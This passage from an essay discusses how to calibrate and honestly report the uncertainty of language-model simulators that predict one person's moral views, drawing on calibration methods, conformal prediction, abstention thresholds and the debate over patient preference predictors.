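A simulator can pass the expected-belief check without using any information about the woman. The base-rate predictor gives everyone 60% both before and after an argument, so it passes perfectly. Paleka and colleagues make the same point about a forecaster that answers 50% to every question.

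A simulator can also pass while getting the effect of the arguments backwards. Suppose the first argument would leave the woman with a 90% chance of "yes" and the second with a 30% chance. If both arguments are equally likely, the average is 60%. A simulator that swapped the two numbers would have the same average. So the check might not catch a model such as GPT-5.1, whose simulated voters became more hostile when real ones became less so.

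Coherence also doesn't determine how far a probability should move in response to new evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) illustrates this with coins. An ideal observer who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. This is 60% after two heads in three tosses and also after 59 heads in 98. One more head raises the first probability to 67% but the second only to 60.4%, and both observers are coherent. A simulator might treat three relevant sentences in the woman's letters as if they were 98. It would then barely respond to anything else it learned about her, but it would still pass the check.

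This may help explain why the expected-belief check was a poor guide to accuracy in the study by Paleka and colleagues. Across the forecasters they tested, the correlation between failing the check and having a worse Brier score ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure. Another check was a much better guide, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.92. It requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B if A happens, to equal the probability that both happen. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails this second check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

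Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should train language models to be consistent, but would combine this with training on correct answers, because a model could otherwise be consistent in some trivial way. For reflective views, this training would need a stand-in for the correct answers, such as what participants say after a deliberative poll.

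## What would make the reported uncertainty more honest

The cheapest remedy leaves the simulator as it is and changes only the probabilities it reports. Engineers usually do this with log-odds, ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T. Platt scaling multiplies them by one number and adds another:

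temperature scaling: ℓ′ = ℓ/T

Platt scaling: ℓ′ = aℓ + c

The engineer chooses T, or a and c, to make the corrected probabilities fit people's known answers. The choice of method matters when a simulator is biased toward one answer. Suppose it predicts an 80% chance of "yes" for each person in a group, but only 30% say "yes". No positive T can bring 80% below 50%, but Platt scaling can turn it into 30% by adding c = −2.2.

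*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested both corrections on a related task. Language models rated texts for qualities such as politeness and hate speech, and gave their confidence that each rating was within a set distance of the human rating. The table gives averages over nine data sets for four of the paper's eight models.

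| Model | ECE: original | ECE: temperature | ECE: Platt | Brier: original | Brier: temperature | Brier: Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.533 | 0.256 | 0.031 | 0.485 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.403 | 0.251 | 0.023 | 0.376 | 0.258 | 0.161 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 | 0.212 | 0.024 | 0.419 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.517 | 0.225 | 0.018 | 0.493 | 0.250 | 0.179 |

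After temperature scaling, the Brier scores are about the same as always predicting 50% would give, so the method may have reached the limit described above.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer temperature scaling. They found that Platt scaling squeezed confidence into a narrow range around the overall share of correct ratings, which they call resolution collapse. Platt scaling has the lower Brier score for every model in their results, although they say its high Brier scores are evidence of this collapse. Platt scaling also keeps predictions in the same order as long as a is positive, so it can't destroy information that the original confidence contained. The range is more likely narrow because the original confidence contained little information about which ratings were right.

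They also trained BERT, a small and much older language model, on GPT-5-nano's ratings and stated confidence. This method needs no human answers, so it would be convenient for unfamiliar questions. It reduced the average ECE to 0.228 and the Brier score to 0.248. These results were far worse than those from Platt scaling on the same data sets and hardly better than those from a constant 50%.

The value of c may not apply to unfamiliar moral questions, because it records the direction of the simulator's bias on familiar ones. The simulator may be biased in the opposite direction on questions about digital minds, and more answers about meat or medicine won't show whether it is.

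### Another meaning of "calibrated"

*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to calibrate digital twins on questions that nobody has answered, where "calibration" means bringing simulated answers closer to real ones. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from matching confidence to accuracy, which is what the engineer needs. A twin of the woman could give answers closer to hers and still report far too much confidence in them.

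Their method may still help with unfamiliar questions. Suppose 2,000 people have answered questions about animals, property and souls, and their twins have answered the same questions plus one about digital minds. The engineer fits a regression that predicts the twins' answers about digital minds from their other answers, then applies it to the people's real answers. This can work even if the twins are wrong about individuals, as long as the questions are related in the same way among twins as among people.

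Fan and colleagues tested this on 500 people's film ratings, with twins run on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. When they hid all the human ratings of a film, the twins' ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.349 on average. Putting each person's ratings of other films in the prompt raised this to 0.406, and the regression raised it to 0.516.

It is much harder to know whether the method's assumption holds for digital minds. The twins may connect digital minds with animal welfare because philosophers do, while most people connect them with religion or with losing their jobs. Without human answers about digital minds, no one could detect this mismatch from the data. The film test was easier because the researchers chose the films with the fewest missing ratings, and the model's training data probably included a good deal about them.

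### Sets and ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a probability with a set of possible answers, which should contain the right one a chosen share of the time, say 90%. The engineer takes 99 past predictions and scores each real answer's surprise as 1 minus the probability the simulator gave it. She uses the 90th smallest score, say 0.65, as the cutoff. For each new prediction, she keeps every answer with a surprise of at most 0.65, which means a probability of at least 35%. If the simulator gives the woman a 60% chance of "yes", both answers stay in the set because "no" has 40%, but if it gives her an 80% chance, "no" has only 20% and is dropped.

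The guarantee holds because, if the new case is like the old ones, its surprise is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the cases wouldn't change how probable the data are. But the woman's answer about digital minds isn't exchangeable with 99 answers about meat and medicine. Its surprise may be much more likely to land in the last ten places, and the procedure doesn't detect this.

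Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across people, so the set could contain the right answer 95% of the time for eight people in nine and 50% of the time for the ninth.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a similar idea to estimate the share of a population that would answer "yes". If a share ȳ of k simulated people say "yes", their range is

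ȳ ± z √(C ȳ(1 − ȳ)/k)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% range, and C is a number above 1 that widens the range. With C = 2 and 60% "yes" answers, 20 simulated people give a range of 30 to 90%, and 1,000 give 56 to 64%. The second range is misleadingly narrow, because running the simulator more often reduces sampling error but not the simulator's bias.

Huang and colleagues therefore learn k from data. They take similar questions that real people have answered, simulate answers to each, and check how often the range misses the real share. They then pick the largest k for which misses stay rare at k and at every smaller value. For yes-or-no questions, this k also measures how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model. If k is 20, the model's answers are about as informative as answers from 20 people, however many it produces.

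The researchers found that this number varied considerably across models and subject areas, so an engineer can't learn it from questions about medicine and assume it holds for digital minds. Their range also describes the population, so even a perfect range would give the woman only a base rate.

The engineer could do better by calibrating on 19 topics that are unfamiliar to the people she surveys. For each topic, she would record the gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes" answers. If a twentieth topic is exchangeable with these, there is at least a 95% chance that its gap will be no larger than the largest of the 19. She would need to do a lot of surveying to get one rather wide range for her prediction, and the 95% guarantee would fail if she had picked digital minds as the twentieth topic because it was stranger than the rest.

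### Several answers from the same person

Training a simulator on pairs of answers from the same person could teach it to distinguish what it doesn't know about that person from how much the person's own answers vary, as *Experts Don't Cheat* proposes. No published study seems to have trained a simulator of individuals this way, although researchers already collect some of the data needed.

Researchers often ask people the same questions again after about two weeks, but they use the second answers to grade simulators. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains the usual method, which divides the simulator's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduces her own answers. The resulting score doesn't show which questions she wavered on, and a simulator would need to learn that.

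Unfamiliar questions are also hard to ask twice. Someone who first hears about digital minds in a survey may think about them for the next two weeks, so the question is no longer unfamiliar when she answers it again. The engineer could train the simulator on pairs of answers about familiar topics instead. But people probably waver more on matters they have never thought about, so the simulator would underestimate how much their answers to new questions vary.

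### Declining to answer

A simulator can also leave a question for the person to answer when its confidence is low, as the online-survey system with the 75% threshold did. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives a procedure for choosing such a threshold.

The engineer decides what share of mistakes she will accept among the answered questions, say 20%, and lists K possible thresholds in advance. For each threshold, she counts the n past predictions that pass it, finds the fraction R that were wrong, and adds a safety margin:

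upper bound = R + √(ln(K/δ)/(2n))

Here δ is the risk she accepts of the guarantee failing. Of the thresholds with a bound of 20% or less, she uses the one that lets the simulator answer the most questions. If no threshold qualifies, the simulator shouldn't answer any.

With ten thresholds and δ = 5%, a threshold that passed 200 predictions, 20 of them wrong, has a bound of 21.5% and doesn't qualify. If it had passed 2,000 predictions with the same 10% error rate, the bound would be 13.6% and it would qualify.

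Dong and Shinnou tested the procedure on question answering with seven language models, and the error rate stayed within the chosen limits. The procedure is harder to apply to predictions about people because its formula needs independent cases. If the simulator misjudges how people see digital minds, it makes related mistakes about all 2,000 of them, so their answers may provide little more information than a single case. The procedure also assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate it. A new topic breaks that assumption. Confidence usually falls less than accuracy does, so the simulator will answer too often.

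Keeping only a model's confident answers can distort the overall picture. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate about 4,000 sentences from the minutes of the US central bank for whether they favoured tighter or looser monetary policy, and estimated how strongly the ratings followed changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.0855 with human labels, 0.0477 with all of GPT-5-nano's ratings, and 0.0261 with only the ratings that had a stated confidence above 90. A simulator that answers only for people it is sure about could similarly misrepresent public opinion by leaving out unusual people.

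A rule that doesn't depend on confidence would be safer on new topics. The engineer could have the simulator answer only when the person has already answered a similar question. Someone would have to judge what counts as similar, since the reworded scenarios showed that changing one word can reverse people's judgments.

When the simulator does consult the woman, the most useful question to ask her may differ from the one it has to predict. Suppose the engineer can ask her whether only living things matter, and the simulator assigns each answer a 50% probability. One answer would move its prediction about digital minds from 60% to 90% and the other would move it to 30%, so the expected Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15. A question that moved the prediction only to 65% or 55% would lower the expected score to just 0.2375. These gains are the simulator's own estimates, so it may pick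 a poor question on an unfamiliar topic, but her reply will still be evidence about her.

### Learning more about the person

More facts help only if the simulator uses them well. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* tested GPT-5.4-nano on the shopping exercise in Twin-2K-500. Replacing each person's full survey transcript with a learned summary raised the model's accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the other. The summaries came from the same surveys, so the model had apparently failed to use facts already in the transcript, like the models that Dickerson and colleagues gave 20 kidney decisions. But the summaries were specific to the shopping task, and an unfamiliar question has no past answers to show what a summary should include.

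Medical ethicists have argued most about whether learning more about a person can replace asking her. An unconscious patient can't choose her treatment, and few people leave written instructions, so relatives have to guess. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. An older proposal was to predict the patient's wishes from surveys of people similar to her in age, sex and other traits. Critics objected that this ignores her own values and reasons. Earp and colleagues proposed the P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts.

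NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development at the National University of Singapore that learns from a person's choices in medical scenarios and points out inconsistencies in her priorities. An early prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time. This result is promising, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often a simple guess would have agreed with them, or whether the system's suggestions influenced their choices. The agreement rate also doesn't show whether the system would be less confident when it was wrong.

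### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that even a working P4 would face a dilemma. Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived.

In one version, Alice recently wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but it is unnecessary here because her family could read the message. They would also learn when she wrote it and to whom, details that fine-tuning tends to lose.

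In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, but the P4 still produces an answer by falling back on patterns in the general population. Older predictors also relied on such patterns, but everyone knew they did. With the P4, the family may believe the answer comes from Alice's own values, so it is unhelpful and possibly misleading.

Marchegiani also considers mixed evidence. Alice spent years repeating her church's teaching that withdrawing life support is a sin, but she has recently told a friend she has doubts. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to follow the more frequent statements. She proposes a search tool that shows the family Alice's own words on both sides, with dates and sources. The tool would expose more private information. It would also leave the family to weigh the evidence themselves, which Marchegiani counts as an advantage.

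The dilemma is weaker when the evidence falls between a direct statement and nothing at all, as much of the evidence about unfamiliar moral questions does. Suppose the woman's letters contain five remarks about pigs, pain and machines, and each is 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would favour protecting digital minds as from someone who wouldn't. If the remarks are independent and the starting odds are even, the odds that she would favour protection become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of about 88%. A reader who looked at the remarks one by one might dismiss each as too weak to matter, but a simulator could combine them, which a search tool doesn't do.

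The same example supports Marchegiani's worry. If the five remarks all repeat one thought the woman had after a documentary, they should count as one, and the right figure is 60%. A simulator that counts repetitions as new evidence would report 88%. The engineer should therefore keep the remarks and their dates next to the number, so that a reader can see whether the remarks are separate. A simulator that reads the letters in its prompt can also use the dates, although Marchegiani doubts that years of someone's messages would fit in the prompt.

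*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the P4 and argues that we should compare it with what happens now. Relatives often guess wrong or find the responsibility very stressful, and some patients have no relatives. The paper proposes using the P4 alongside relatives and doctors, not instead of them. It adds that a P4 could cite evidence for its prediction, such as an email in which the patient said he would never want to live in a certain state. That would make the P4 more like Marchegiani's search tool, provided someone checks that the email exists and really was the reason for the prediction.

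Earp and colleagues' evidence for accuracy is still indirect. They cite a machine-learning prototype by Starke and colleagues that predicted patients' preferences with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. They also cite agents that Park and colleagues built from interviews, which scored about 85%. Both they and Marchegiani sometimes treat such figures as plain accuracy, but the 85% is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent with a score of 85% is right only 68% of the time.

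Earp and colleagues also accept that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who can no longer answer. They propose testing predictors on healthy people's choices in hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, on patients shortly before they lose the capacity to decide. This is a sensible way to compare a P4 with relatives. But Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict what fits the patient's deeper values, not whatever she would choose. For example, it shouldn't reject a treatment just because she was terrified of needles. The proposed tests measure whether it predicts people's stated choices, so a P4 that correctly looked past the fear of needles would score worse.

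On unfamiliar questions, Marchegiani's argument is a stronger reason to label a prediction with the evidence behind it than to give up prediction. A population-based guess can be perfectly calibrated, but it is dishonest to let people think it is based on the woman's letters. Earp and colleagues' argument supports using an imperfect predictor where the alternative is worse, but the two have to be compared on the same kind of question. Even if a P4 predicts choices about feeding tubes better than relatives do, we can't assume that it would also predict views on digital minds better.

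### A report with separate lines

A simulator could report its best guess and each source of doubt separately, instead of a single figure of 60%. The entries below are invented examples of what it might report about the woman and the question about digital minds.

| Line | Example entry | How to test such entries |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 60% chance of "yes"; 55% without her letters | Brier score on a stand-in, such as a deliberative poll |
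| Ignorance about her | Variance of 0.09: the letters fit two kinds of people equally well, with a 90% and a 30% chance of "yes" | Pairs of answers, or extra facts about people |
| Her own variation | Variance of 0.15, which would remain if we knew which kind of person she was | Repeated questions |
| Reflection procedure | One month, a fixed reading list and two discussion partners; 75% "yes" if she first spends a year with a digital companion | Groups of people who follow each procedure |
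| Unfamiliarity | No close earlier answers; on 19 other new topics, the predicted share of "yes" was off by up to 30 points | Topics that the engineer keeps out of calibration |

The engineer needs a separate procedure for each line of the table. If she just asks a language model to fill it in, she gets several stated confidences instead of one, with no better reason to trust them. Pairs of answers and repeated questions can test only predictions of what people say now, so the split between ignorance and variation remains a guess for the views people would hold after reflection.

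The best guess of 60% should already include whatever correction the engineer learned from other new topics, so the line on unfamiliarity shouldn't lower it a second time. The 30 points describe how wrong the simulator could still be about people's views on this topic, for instance because it wrongly predicts how people like the woman see computer programs.

The report should include the 55% because of Marchegiani's criticism. By comparing it with the 60%, a reader can see that the letters moved the estimate by only five points, so most of the 60% comes from what other people think. The report should also quote the passages that moved the estimate. The 2024 proposal for the P4 also included a prediction of how certain the patient is and how strong her preferences are. The report could add that on another line, but a reader shouldn't mistake the woman's own doubt for the simulator's.

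### Would the report only say "ask her"?

On many unfamiliar questions, the report will show a best guess close to the base rate, a lot of ignorance and no close earlier answers. A reader could reasonably conclude that we should just ask the woman. That is easier and better if she is available and we want to know what she thinks tonight. *Twin-2K-500* and similar benchmarks don't settle how often a simulator could make asking people unnecessary. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that these benchmarks test how well twins predict people's answers, not how much surveying the twins could replace.

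The separate lines help us decide what to ask, because 60% on its own doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. If most of it is ignorance about her, one direct question may remove most of it. With the variances in the table, a "yes" tonight would raise the chance of a "yes" on a later evening only from 60% to 75%, so it would be worth asking more than once. If her answer depends mainly on whether she spends a year with a digital companion, we should ask whether she would trust the judgment she formed that way.

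Asking her also doesn't give us her reflective view. She can tell us what she thinks now and how she would like to reflect, but we can learn her conclusion only if she does the reflecting or someone predicts it. The report is most useful when the reflection would take too long or there are thousands of questions, because it can show which few she should spend time on.

The objection is hardest to answer when the woman has died or can no longer decide. Even then, the report may show that someone should have asked her while she could still answer. If the simulator estimates 60% and would have estimated 55% without her letters, her family has very little reason to prefer its guess to their own.
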